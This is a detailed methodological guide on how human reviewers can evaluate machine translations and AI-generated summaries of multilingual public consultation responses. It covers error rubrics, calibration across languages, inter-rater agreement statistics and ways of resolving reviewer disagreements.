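A perfect translation gets 0, and there is no lower limit. The formula doesn't adjust for length, so a translation with two major errors gets −10, and the same translation pasted in twice gets −20.

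In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark major and minor errors but don't classify them by type. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their marks still in view, and that score is the result. Kocmi and his co-authors found that weighting a major error 4.8 times as heavily as a minor one best predicted the annotators' scores. That ratio is close to MQM's 5.

XSTS, or crosslingual Semantic Text Similarity, is a five-point scale for meaning alone. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, define the levels roughly as follows:

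- 5: the two texts are equivalent in meaning and style.
- 4: they are paraphrases that differ only in expression, such as formality, emphasis or idiom.
- 3: they are mostly equivalent, and only unimportant details differ.
- 2: they share some details, but an important difference changes the meaning.
- 1: they have little in common.

Evaluators don't mark a translation down for being ungrammatical if the source is too. This suits public input, which people often type in a hurry.

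ESA and XSTS both did well in their first tests, with some qualifications. The 2024 study compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. ESA annotators typically took 34 seconds per passage and MQM annotators 49. The paper reports this as a 32% reduction, though pooling everyone's times gives 23%. Scores from two groups of ESA annotators correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for MQM. That comparison probably overstates ESA's advantage, because one of the two sets of MQM annotations came from a separate project that used a different tool and whose annotators marked more than six times as many errors.

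Licht and her co-authors tested a four-point version of XSTS, which asks evaluators about meaning, in six languages. Agreement between evaluators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.55 with XSTS and 0.43 with direct assessment. For translation into English, the direction the ministry needs, the gap was smaller (0.43 against 0.34), and evaluators of Spanish and Indonesian agreed less under XSTS than under direct assessment.

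Individual annotators aren't very consistent either. When MQM experts in the ESA study annotated the same documents again two months later, only 29% of their errors overlapped with their earlier ones, and only 12% also matched in severity and type. A rubric with thirty kinds of error may therefore be hard to apply consistently.

### What WMT used in 2025 and 2026

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the best-known comparison of translation systems. In 2025 its professional annotators used ESA for every language pair they evaluated except English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, where they used MQM. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that one system ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse when people judged it. The human reference translations reached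 the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, so the ministry shouldn't treat a professional translation as the right answer just because a person wrote it. Even the best systems struggled with non-standard text, which is common in public comments.

WMT (2026) planned a contrastive evaluation for 2026, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, and the average disagreement between annotators from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale. The method would help the ministry choose between translation models, but it can't be used in the main review, where each response has only one translation.

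In a smaller but more relevant experiment in the same paper, annotators saw one translation at a time. They used either ordinary ESA or a version with clearer instructions, an interactive tutorial, and a scale with steps of 5 and a description of what each range meant. With these changes, average disagreement fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but each passage took about 11% longer. The changes were tested together, so it's impossible to tell which helped, but none is expensive.

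WMT also considered asking systems to reproduce a writer's emotional style, including spellings like "yuhuuuuuu", and planned to count failure to follow instructions as an error. Under that rule, losing the writer's tone is an error if the system was asked to keep it. The ministry's instructions to both the model and the reviewers should explicitly ask for tone to be kept.

RATE, another recent scheme, comes closer to what the ministry needs. As described in *Beyond Prompts* (2026), it has five severity levels, distinguishes errors of meaning from other errors, and scores accuracy and fluency separately. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's own ESA annotations covered only 21% of the errors that RATE annotators found, but a second set of ESA annotations covered 52%. Much of the gap between RATE and WMT's annotations therefore seems to come from who did the annotating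 rather than from the scheme.

Software can now also apply schemes like these. *Beyond Prompts* reports a model-based evaluator that finds errors about as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports an automatic rubric that scored 651 translations between Chinese and English far more consistently than ten human annotators did. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and both comparisons used languages with plenty of training text.

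### How a reversed opinion gets a respectable score

In the tutorial for ESA annotators in the 2024 study, the recommended scores for translations of the German sentence *Der Hund ist rausgerannt* ("The dog ran outside") are 20% for "The dog stayed inside" and 5% for "The walked outside", which omits the dog. That order is reasonable for judging translation quality, since the second sentence is barely English, but it should be reversed for counting opinions. A reader can see that "The walked outside" is missing something and check the original, but has no reason to check "The dog stayed inside". The XSTS guide similarly gives a translation in which birds fly into a nest instead of out of it level 2, one level above texts about different subjects.

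MQM has a different weakness. One major error that turns a supporter into an opponent adds 5 penalty points, and so do five clumsy phrases that leave the opinion intact. The ministry couldn't tell from the total score which had happened.

Evaluators using XSTS ignore clumsy phrasing, but they can also give a 4 to a translation that differs from the original in emphasis, implication and idiom. The invented Filipino complaint and its translation, "It is up to you whether to continue", differ in all three. A conscientious evaluator could give the translation a 4, and the ministry would still count an angry patient as satisfied.

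### Seven questions about the translation

The ministry can ask reviewers the same seven questions about every response instead of asking for one score. Reviewers answer each question with "same", "changed", "not in the response" or "cannot judge", and rate each change as minor or major. Because the questions are fixed, reviewers don't have to find errors and then classify them, as they do in MQM, so their answers should be more repeatable than MQM classifications. The ministry can check this in the pilot.

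The invented examples in the table are in English so that every reviewer can learn from the same set. Reviewers in each language can add their own, such as *bahala na kayo* for Filipino. The second column represents a careful translation of the response.

| Question | What the person meant | Minor change | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position:** is the person still for, against or undecided? | "I'm not against the chatbot." | "I don't mind the chatbot." | "I'm against the chatbot." |
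| **Strength:** is the view as firm as it was? | "It must never see patient records." | "It must not see patient records." | "I'd prefer it not to see patient records." |
| **Target:** is it about the same person or thing? | "The ministry ignored us. The nurses did what they could." | "The ministry ignored us. The staff did what they could." | "The nurses ignored us." |
| **Reasons:** is the explanation the same? | "I gave up because it doesn't understand Hausa." | "I gave up because it's bad at Hausa." | "I gave up because I don't understand it." |
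| **Conditions and exceptions:** are the limits still there? | "It's fine for bookings, but not for medical advice." | "It's fine for bookings, but not for medical matters." | "It's fine." |
| **Irony or idiom:** does the phrase still do the same job? | "Wonderful, another machine that can't hear me." | "Another machine that can't hear me." | "It's wonderful to have another machine." |
| **Kind of answer:** is a refusal to answer still a refusal, and a "no" still a "no"? | "Nothing." (The person has no worries.) | "Nothing much." | "No comment." |

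The last question covers answers like the "none" in Pew's survey.

The questions overlap. Misreading sarcasm usually changes the position as well, so the reviewer should mark both. The ministry then counts the response once in the overall error rate and once under each question marked in the breakdown.

An eighth question is whether someone who read only the translation would understand what this person wants the ministry to know. It helps catch problems the other questions miss. Kocmi and his co-authors replaced parts of some translations with random words to check whether annotators were paying attention. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original translation in 86% of cases, but marked the random words as an error in only 56%. People can evidently tell that a translation is bad without marking the words responsible. If a reviewer answers "no" to the eighth question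 after marking nothing as changed, the software should ask for a short explanation.

Reviewers can note bad grammar, repetition and stiff wording in an optional comment box, but these don't count as errors. In SEATauBench, Nguyen and colleagues used "minor issue" for wording that leaves the meaning unchanged, whereas in the opinion rubric even a minor change is a change of meaning. Making a casual greeting formal is a change of style, but if a translation makes an insult polite, the reviewer should mark a change of strength.

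### Severity depends on what the ministry will report

An error is major if it would alter how the ministry counts or reports the response. To test this, reviewers can ask whether a colleague who read only the translation would record a different position, choose a different theme or leave the response out.

By this test, the same mistake can be major in one consultation and minor in another. For example, "I gave up because it doesn't understand Hausa" might be translated as "I gave up because I don't understand it". This doesn't matter if the ministry will only report how many people have stopped using the chatbot, but if it will also report why, the error turns a complaint about language into one about usability. The ministry therefore has to decide what it will report, and tell the reviewers, before they start.

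A theme that looked unimportant in March may be the main finding in June, though, so it's worth storing what changed separately from how serious the reviewer thought it was. If the ministry later decides to report people's reasons, it can reopen only the items where a reviewer marked "reasons" as changed, instead of repeating the whole review. Quotations need a stricter standard because readers will take every word as the respondent's own. Someone should recheck the wording of each one before publication, including minor changes.

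The rubric's main result is the share of responses with at least one major error. It produces no total score. Suppose reviewers find major errors in 24 of 120 Hausa responses, with errors in position in 9 of them, reasons in 8, irony or idiom in 6 and target in 5. These counts add up to 28 because some responses have more than one kind of error. The ministry would publish 24 out of 120, or 20%, and give the breakdown to the team that maintains the pipeline.

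### A German sentence scored in full

The 2024 ESA study also includes a real machine translation error. The system translated the German sentence *Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben* as "He postponed the meeting again yesterday." Kocmi and his co-authors point out that "He" should be "You" or "They". *Sie haben* can mean either here because *Sie* is capitalized at the start of a sentence whether or not it is the formal "you".

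The sentence didn't come from a consultation. But suppose a patient sent it to the health ministry as a comment on its public meetings. The reviewer would answer like this:

| Question | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Not in the response | The patient reports what happened without arguing for or against anything. |
| Strength | Same | "Again" translates *wieder*, the only hint of impatience. |
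| Target | Changed, major | "You" would blame the ministry and "they" some other group, but "he" blames one unknown man. |
| Reasons | Not in the response | The patient doesn't say why the meeting moved. |
| Conditions and exceptions | Not in the response | There are none. |
| Irony or idiom | Not in the response | The wording is literal. |
| Kind of answer | Same | Both versions are real answers. |
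| Overall | No | A reader of the translation wouldn't know whom the patient is complaining about. |

The "major" rating is right if the ministry plans to report complaints about its own conduct, because this complaint could be left out of the count. If the ministry counts only complaints about postponed meetings, the response stays in the right group and the error is minor.

If the system wrote "They postponed the meeting again yesterday", the reviewer shouldn't mark an error, because that is a legitimate reading of the German. No English pronoun keeps both readings open. The form needs a box for "the original is ambiguous and the translation chose one reading", so that an analyst can check the surrounding text or at least avoid quoting the sentence as a complaint about someone else.

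### Questions for themes and summaries

In the fourth step of the protocol, the reviewer compares the machine's themes with their own. Where they differ, the reviewer can mark a wrong theme, a missing theme, a theme with the right subject but the wrong direction, or a response that no listed theme fits. Wrong direction is a separate option because theme names often contain an opinion. For example, the response "I'm not worried about privacy" is about privacy but doesn't belong under "Privacy concerns".

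For summaries, the ministry can adapt a method from *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Eight models summarised 150 English documents, and seven of them also summarised Chinese translations of the same documents. Annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors to score faithfulness. They also checked whether the summary contained each of the document's key facts, which are short statements of one essential piece of information, to score completeness and conciseness.

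Three annotators checked each item. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79 for matching key facts but only 0.58 for finding factual errors. Deciding whether a claim goes too far is evidently harder than deciding whether a point is present. A ministry that can afford a second reviewer for only part of the summary should therefore have that person check claims. Both figures may be somewhat high because annotators saw a model's verdict before giving their own.

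The leading models were less faithful in Chinese than in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 89% for faithfulness in English and 83% in Chinese. Completeness also dropped for Llama 3.1, from 39% in English to 25% in Chinese. Stricter Chinese annotators and the machine translation of the source documents could each explain part of these differences, but they are still a good reason to check the summary separately for each language.

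The study used language models to extract and validate the key facts. For public input, reviewers should list the key facts instead, because a model that misses a complaint when summarizing may also miss it when listing key facts. The main views reviewers write down before opening the summary can serve as this list.

Summaries of opinions often merge views that people would want to keep apart, and checks for faithfulness and completeness don't fully cover this problem. If 15 people want the chatbot gone and 12 want to keep it for bookings only, "people want changes to the chatbot" is true of all 27, and a reviewer checking for completeness might tick off both views. To test for merging, the reviewer can ask whether the ministry could satisfy one group while ignoring or angering the other. If it could, the summary should mention the two views separately.

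The examples below are also invented.

| Error | What people wrote | Output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong theme | "Carry on if you like, it's your problem." | "Leave the decision to health officials" |
| Missing theme | "It got my symptoms wrong and sent them to my employer." | "Accuracy of answers", without "Privacy" |
| Wrong direction | "I'm not worried about privacy." | "Privacy concerns" |
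| Unsupported claim in a summary | 6 of 50 people ask for a human on the phone. | "Most respondents want to speak to a human." |
| Omission from a summary | 20 of 50 say the chatbot fails in their language. | The summary doesn't mention language. |
| Merged views in a summary | 15 want the chatbot removed and 12 want it for bookings only. | "Respondents want changes to the chatbot." |

In a summary, an error is major if it would change what the ministry concludes about a group or does in response. Writing "most" instead of "six out of fifty" is therefore a major error, even if the rest of the sentence is accurate.

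### When a reviewer cannot judge

Some responses are too short, garbled or local for a reviewer to understand. Without a "cannot judge" option, reviewers guess, and many will probably guess that the translation is fine because it reads well. The form should ask reviewers who choose this option why they can't judge: the original is unclear, they don't know the dialect or a particular term, or the text is incomplete. If the reviewer doesn't know the dialect, the item needs another reviewer. If the original is unclear to everyone, the ministry may have to report that it doesn't know what the person meant.

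The results should account for items that reviewers can't judge. Suppose reviewers read 120 Filipino responses, find major errors in 9 and can't judge 12. Leaving out the 12 gives an error rate of 9 out of 108, or 8.3%. This assumes that the pipeline did as well on the unclear responses as on the rest, which is optimistic. The rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 7.5%, if all 12 translations were right, to 17.5%, if all 12 were wrong. The ministry should publish the number of unjudged items along with the error rate. If the range is this wide, it should also find another reviewer before drawing conclusions.

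A reviewer who chooses "cannot judge" far more often than colleagues who work in the same language may be unusually careful, or may not know the subject well enough. Reading a few of the items together usually shows which explanation is right.

### Piloting the rubric

Before the main review, two people per language can try the rubric on about 20 responses that aren't in the sample. They should work separately and then discuss every item they disagreed on. Some disagreements will come from the responses and others from the form. For example, if one reviewer marks lost sarcasm as a change of position and the other marks only irony, the instructions should say that both apply. The ministry is reading all 100 Quechua responses, so the Quechua pilot has to use some of them, and someone other than the pilot reviewers should review those again at the end.

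Reviewers can take a short tutorial before they start. In the ESA study, annotators had to answer every tutorial item correctly before they could continue. *Contrastive ESA* offers tutorials for 18 language pairs, all with translations into English, so that its designers could be sure which errors the translations contained and how serious they were. Since the ministry's output is in English, it can use one set of English errors for every language.

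The pilot should also have reviewers recheck ten of their items a few days later to see whether they mark the same errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own completed annotations. They deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked, but added 30% more in Chinese-to-English translations and 41% more in English-to-German ones. Even experts miss many errors on a first reading. If the pilot reviewers find many new major errors, the ministry should give people more time per item or have everyone do a second reading.

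Software could also mark suspected errors in advance. In the same study, this brought translators' annotations closer to annotations that people had checked twice. But the researchers had also planted false error marks, and translators kept 13% of them in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator kept 79%. If a review is meant to estimate the error rate, it's safer to leave the translation unmarked.

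The rubric's wording should stay fixed once the main review starts. If the ministry adds a clearer definition of irony halfway through, a rise in irony errors might only reflect the new definition. When a change is unavoidable, reviewers have to review the earlier items again.

### Calibration items shared across languages

Even with a good rubric, some reviewers can be stricter than others. In the ESA study, one group of annotators marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00, on the same translations and under the same instructions. Yet the group that marked more errors gave slightly higher overall scores. If the two groups had worked on different languages, the ministry might have concluded that one language's translations were more than twice as bad as the other's.

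Licht and her co-authors dealt with this by giving evaluators in every language the same calibration set, 1,000 pairs of English texts. Each pair consisted of a machine translation and a human translation of the same sentence. Earlier evaluators had already agreed on how similar the pairs were, so the new evaluators' average on the set showed how strict they were. The correction is a simple shift:

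adjusted score = raw score + (agreed average − evaluators' average on the calibration set)

If the agreed average is 3.0 and a group's average is 3.2, the group is too generous, so 0.2 is subtracted from all its scores. The corrections could be large. For translation into English, Slovenian had a raw score of 4.88 and Bulgarian 3.70. Calibration changed the scores to 4.47 and 4.19, removing about three quarters of the gap.

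There was no true score to check the calibration against. Calibrated scores correlated better with an automatic metric than uncalibrated ones did (0.95 instead of 0.90 for translation into English), though Licht and her co-authors have a low opinion of that metric. They also tried assuming that the human translations were equally good in every language, which worked less well. WMT's experience with human references in 2025 suggests why that assumption is risky. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a much larger translation project, later adopted both XSTS and the calibration set.

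The ministry can do the same with about 40 pairs. Each pair has a careful English version of an invented response and a second English version that may contain a known error. Every reviewer reads English well, so the Hausa and Arabic reviewers can judge identical items with the same seven questions. This tests reviewers' strictness more directly than having Filipino reviewers check ordinary English output, because the right answers are known in advance. It doesn't test how well anyone reads Hausa, so the ministry still needs planted errors in the original language for that.

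A simple shift won't work for yes-or-no judgements. The ministry needs two numbers for each group of reviewers: the share of real major errors they catch and the share of acceptable items they wrongly flag. Then

true error rate ≈ (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the calibration set has 20 pairs with a major error and 20 without. The Filipino reviewers catch 18 of the errors and wrongly flag 3 of the good pairs. The Hausa reviewers catch 14 and flag no good pairs. In the main review, the Filipino reviewers flag 21% of responses and the Hausa reviewers 14%. The formula gives an estimated major-error rate of (0.21 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15), or 8%, for Filipino and 0.14 ÷ 0.70, or 20%, for Hausa. The Hausa translations therefore have the higher estimated error rate, even though reviewers flagged a smaller share of them.

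The ministry should not publish those corrected figures, because three false alarms in 20 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 5% to 36%, and over that range the Filipino estimate runs from 19% down to zero. Including more good pairs would narrow that range, which matters because false alarms distort the estimates most when errors are rare and most items are good. With only 40 pairs, the ministry should use the results to find groups whose standards differ and retrain them before the main review. If the groups still differ after retraining, it should publish their calibration results next to the error rates and avoid ranking the languages.

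Licht and her co-authors kept only pairs on which earlier evaluators had agreed, which makes the agreed scores dependable but may leave out the hardest cases. For opinions, the hardest cases include polite sarcasm and half-hearted support, where reviewers are most likely to apply different standards. The ministry can include a few such pairs without a fixed right answer and use them only to compare how reviewers in different languages respond.

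## Measuring agreement between reviewers and settling their disagreements

Two Filipino reviewers can use the same rubric, do equally well on the calibration items and still disagree about whether a translation lost the writer's anger. If that happens often, the error rate depends on who read which response. To find out how often reviewers disagree, the ministry can have a second person review some items in each language and compare the two sets of answers.

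The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's answers, because people who check finished coding probably leave most of it alone. At the UK Department for Transport, two researchers separately coded 50 responses to a question on transport strategy, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77. For two further questions, each researcher coded all the responses to one question and then checked a tenth of the other's finished coding. The agreement score was 0.99, though the questions differed and the department doesn't say which measure the 0.99 refers to.

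### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which two reviewers gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who each pass 95% of translations at random will agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the product of the two reviewers' flag rates plus the product of their pass rates. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It suits two reviewers who have judged the same items and given each item one answer, such as "major error" or "no major error".

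Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures in language research, that alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing answers, which helps if a third Arabic reviewer judged only half of the items. James also treats alpha and kappa as equivalent for two reviewers with no missing answers. This is nearly right, but kappa gives a slightly higher score to a pair who differ in strictness, because it keeps the two reviewers' flag rates separate while alpha pools them.

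Alpha can give partial credit, which matters for themes because a response can have several. The usual choice is MASI distance (the name stands for "measuring agreement on set-valued items"):

distance = 1 − m × (themes both reviewers chose ÷ themes either reviewer chose)

Here m is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a theme the other lacks, and 0 if they share no themes. Suppose one reviewer assigns "Accuracy of answers" and "Doesn't work in my language" to the invented Filipino complaint, and another assigns only "Accuracy of answers". The distance is 1 − 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.67. If the second reviewer had also chosen "Privacy", it would be 1 − 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.89.

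The observed disagreement is the average distance between two reviewers' answers to the same response. The expected disagreement is the average distance between answers paired at random from the whole set. If these are 0.3 and 0.9, alpha is 0.67. (The alphas for Pew's whole codebook gave partial credit in a similar way.) "None fits" has to count as a theme of its own, because the formula doesn't work if both reviewers' sets of themes are empty. MASI also treats all themes as equally different, so confusing trust in officials with anger at them counts no more than confusing two near-synonyms.

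Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For yes-or-no decisions, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the two reviewers' average flag rate. With more categories, it is the sum of q(1 − q) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one, where q is the reviewers' average rate of choosing each category. As flags get rarer, AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls and kappa's rises, so the two can give very different scores for the same answers.

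### When errors are rare

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 translations. They agree on passing 92 and flagging 2, and each flags 3 that the other passed.

The reviewers agreed on 94 of 100 items, so raw agreement is 0.94. Each reviewer flagged 5 items, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905, or about 0.93.

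On a common verbal scale, a kappa of 0.37 is only "fair" and an AC1 of 0.93 is "almost perfect". Both calculations are correct. The reviewers nearly always agree about good translations and mostly disagree about bad ones, which is easier to see from their agreement on flagged items:

2 × items both flagged ÷ (2 × items both flagged + items they split on) = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40

This is the F1 score from earlier, applied to two reviewers. Here, when one reviewer flags an item, there is a 40% chance that the other flags it too. This is the number the ministry should worry about, because the main result of the review is the share of responses with a major error.

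The table adds two more invented pairs of reviewers.

| What happened on 100 items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Agreement on flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag 2, split on 6 (3 each) | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| One flags 5, the other passes everything | 0.95 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Both flag 47, split on 6 (3 each) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

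The second row is a good reason not to rely on AC1 alone. When a reviewer approves everything without reading it, AC1 and raw agreement are slightly higher than for the honest pair in the first row, while kappa correctly drops to zero.

In the third row, where the reviewers flag half of the items, kappa and AC1 are the same. The choice of coefficient also hardly matters when the split is close to even, as it was in the *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026). Its coders judged whether articles were about uncertainty over economic policy. About 61% of the 120 double-coded articles were, and overall kappa was 0.74 and AC1 was 0.76.

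### The Department for Transport's human coders

For eight of the questions in its blind test, the Department for Transport had three crowdworkers decide which themes each response mentioned. It reports an overall agreement of 0.96, but this is mostly agreement that themes were absent. When the department gave presence and absence equal weight, agreement fell to 0.82 on one group of questions and 0.80 on the other.

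Even these lower figures overstate agreement between coders, because they compare each coder with the majority vote of all three, which includes that coder's own vote. If one of three coders dissents, two still match the majority, but only one of the three pairs agrees. Disagreement between coders is therefore exactly twice the disagreement with the majority. The department's separate comparison of the coders with one another shows this (the averages in those rows come from its question-by-question figures).

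| Questions and comparison | Overall agreement | Presence and absence weighted equally | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions, coders with the majority | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Same questions, coders with each other | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Three questions, coders with the majority | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Same questions, coders with each other | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

If the coders on the first five questions agreed on 96% of the absent themes, an equally weighted average of 0.69 means they agreed on only 42% of the present ones. That is close to the 40% agreement on flagged items between the invented reviewers, and these coders were reading ordinary English responses. The ministry shouldn't assume that low agreement in Hausa has much to do with the language until it has seen the figure for its English control.

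### What to publish, and why fixed thresholds mislead

For each language, the ministry should publish four counts: items both reviewers passed, items both flagged, items only the first flagged, and items only the second flagged. Readers can use these to calculate any agreement coefficient for yes-or-no judgments and to see whether one reviewer is much stricter than the other. Alongside the counts, the ministry should report the raw agreement, the agreement on flagged items, and kappa or alpha with a confidence interval. All of these figures should be based on the answers reviewers gave before any discussion.

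Organisers often want a pass mark, such as a kappa of 0.6. The popular labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who call 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they admitted their bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. The Department for Transport quotes a stricter scale, in which 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate".

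The choice of coefficient can also change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, the same ratings gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). The second label isn't really justified, because Landis and Koch designed the scale for kappa. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans, makes a similar mistake by calling values of 0.80 or more "excellent" for both coefficients.

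A bigger problem for the ministry is that the same threshold means different things in different languages. Suppose every reviewer catches 80% of major errors and wrongly flags 2% of good translations, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. With the invented error rates of 2% for Spanish and 40% for Quechua, the expected scores are:

| Equally good reviewers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
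|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (2% errors) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Quechua (40% errors) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

A kappa threshold of 0.6 would fail the Spanish reviewers and pass the Quechua reviewers, although the two groups are equally good. Ranked by AC1, the Spanish reviewers would come out well ahead. To compare reviewers across languages, the ministry should use the shared calibration items, where it knows the right answers. Agreement coefficients are more useful for tracking one language over time or finding the question on which its reviewers disagree most.

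High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right either. As James points out, people can apply a bad guideline consistently. Two reviewers who grew up in Manila could agree perfectly on how to interpret a phrase that means something else in Davao.

### What 30 doubly reviewed items can show

Having a second reviewer read only 30 items gives a very imprecise measure of agreement. Suppose two reviewers decide whether 30 responses mention privacy. They agree that 9 do and 17 don't, and they disagree on the other 4, with each reviewer alone saying yes to 2. Kappa is 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.97, which runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take around 200 items.

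Rare errors make this much worse. If two reviewers each flag one of 30 translations, kappa is 1 (perfect agreement) when they flag the same one and −0.03 (slightly worse than chance) when they don't. When errors are this rare, the ministry should publish the counts without kappa.

The Polish index gives confidence intervals for a sample of similar size. Each pair of its three coders had 40 articles in common. The kappas were 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90, and the interval for the lowest ran from 0.16 to 0.73. Alpha with MASI distance has no simple formula for its interval, but software can resample the responses at random, with replacement, a thousand times or more and recalculate alpha each time. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

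Combining results from five languages, with 30 items each, gives the ministry 150 items, which can help it detect a problem with the rubric. It should calculate an agreement coefficient for each language and average the five, instead of putting all the items into one table. A single table would overstate how well reviewers agree on individual items if Quechua, for example, had more errors than Spanish.

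### Finding out why reviewers disagree

A low agreement score doesn't show what went wrong, so the first step is to examine the items on which reviewers disagreed, sorted by question, reviewer and dialect.

| Cause | Where disagreements appear | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rubric | On one question, in several languages | Ask each reviewer what rule they applied | Rewrite the rule and review the affected items again |
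| Careless reviewer | With one person, whoever the partner is | Look at planted errors, repeated items and time per item | Retrain or replace the reviewer and redo the items |
| Dialect mismatch | On responses in one variety | Show them to speakers of that variety | Reassign all the items in that variety |
| Ambiguous text | Scattered, even among careful reviewers | Ask each reviewer which words support their reading | Record both readings |

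Disagreement between two reviewers doesn't show which of them caused it. In the Polish index, the two coders with a kappa of 0.47 each agreed well with the third coder, so neither looks careless. Perhaps their 40 articles were harder, or they leaned in opposite directions and the third coder fell between them. Having all three code the same articles would have distinguished these explanations.

Asking reviewers how sure they are is of limited help in finding disagreements. The Polish coders disagreed on 15 of the 120 articles. Disagreement was about three times as common when at least one coder had rated their confidence below 2, but checking only those articles would have missed 11 of the 15 disagreements.

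Reviewers sometimes disagree because the categories are too fine. Dahlberg and colleagues used a scheme with up to four levels to classify what people say about democracy, but kept only the top level because agreement was lower at the finer ones. The ministry could likewise merge two themes that its reviewers can't reliably tell apart. It should do this during the pilot, because merging them later would also remove evidence of machine errors.

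### Arabic dialects and agreement

A reviewer who doesn't know a text's dialect can easily seem careless. Most Arabic speakers can read the standard written language but may not understand one another's dialects. Yet dataset builders commonly assign texts to Arabic speakers at random.

*Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) examines how agreement between annotators varies with how dialectal a sentence is, using 15 public datasets. Software scored each sentence from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal). The researchers grouped the sentences into ten bands by score and calculated how often all the annotators of a sentence chose the same label.

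Annotators judged things like sentiment, sarcasm or offensiveness in 12 of the datasets and named the dialect in the other three. In 8 of the 12, full agreement fell clearly as sentences became more dialectal. In the three dialect-naming datasets, agreement was high on the most dialectal sentences because they contained more clues to the dialect.

The fall was most consistent for sentences labelled neutral, not sarcastic or not offensive. Keleg and colleagues suggest that people have to understand a whole sentence to be sure it isn't offensive, but can label it hate speech after recognising a single insult. In one strongly dialectal comment, for example, all three annotators could have relied on the words for "you insect". People may therefore agree on a label without understanding the text. In a consultation, two reviewers might both recognise the word for "doctor" and choose the theme about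 doctors.

The study doesn't prove that mismatch was the cause, because the researchers didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke. People also tend to use dialect for more personal writing, which may be harder for anyone to judge. But the researchers cite two earlier studies that did look at annotators' own dialects. In one, people recognised sarcasm more accurately in their own dialect, and in the other, they were more lenient about possible hate speech in it.

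Keleg and colleagues recommend letting any Arabic speaker review text that is close to the standard language and sending strongly dialectal text to speakers of that dialect. Software can identify the dialect more easily when the text is strongly dialectal. The ministry would therefore need two Moroccan reviewers for its 500 invented Moroccan responses before measuring agreement. If it can find only one, it should say so, because agreement with an Iraqi reviewer would mostly measure how well Iraqis understand Moroccan Arabic.

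### Votes, third readers and discussion

Once the ministry knows why reviewers disagree, it needs a way to settle individual cases. The simplest is a majority vote among three reviewers, which works well for errors that most people notice. If each reviewer independently catches 82% of such errors, the rate for spelling errors in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a majority vote will catch about 91%.

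Majority voting can catch fewer subtle errors than one reviewer working alone. At the experiment's 31% catch rate for errors that took real understanding to spot, a majority of three would catch only about 23%, while at least one of the three would catch 67%. When only one reviewer flags a problem with tone or irony, the other two may have missed it, so the ministry shouldn't let them outvote the flag without a further look. The same applies when a Moroccan reviewer works with two colleagues who don't know the dialect.

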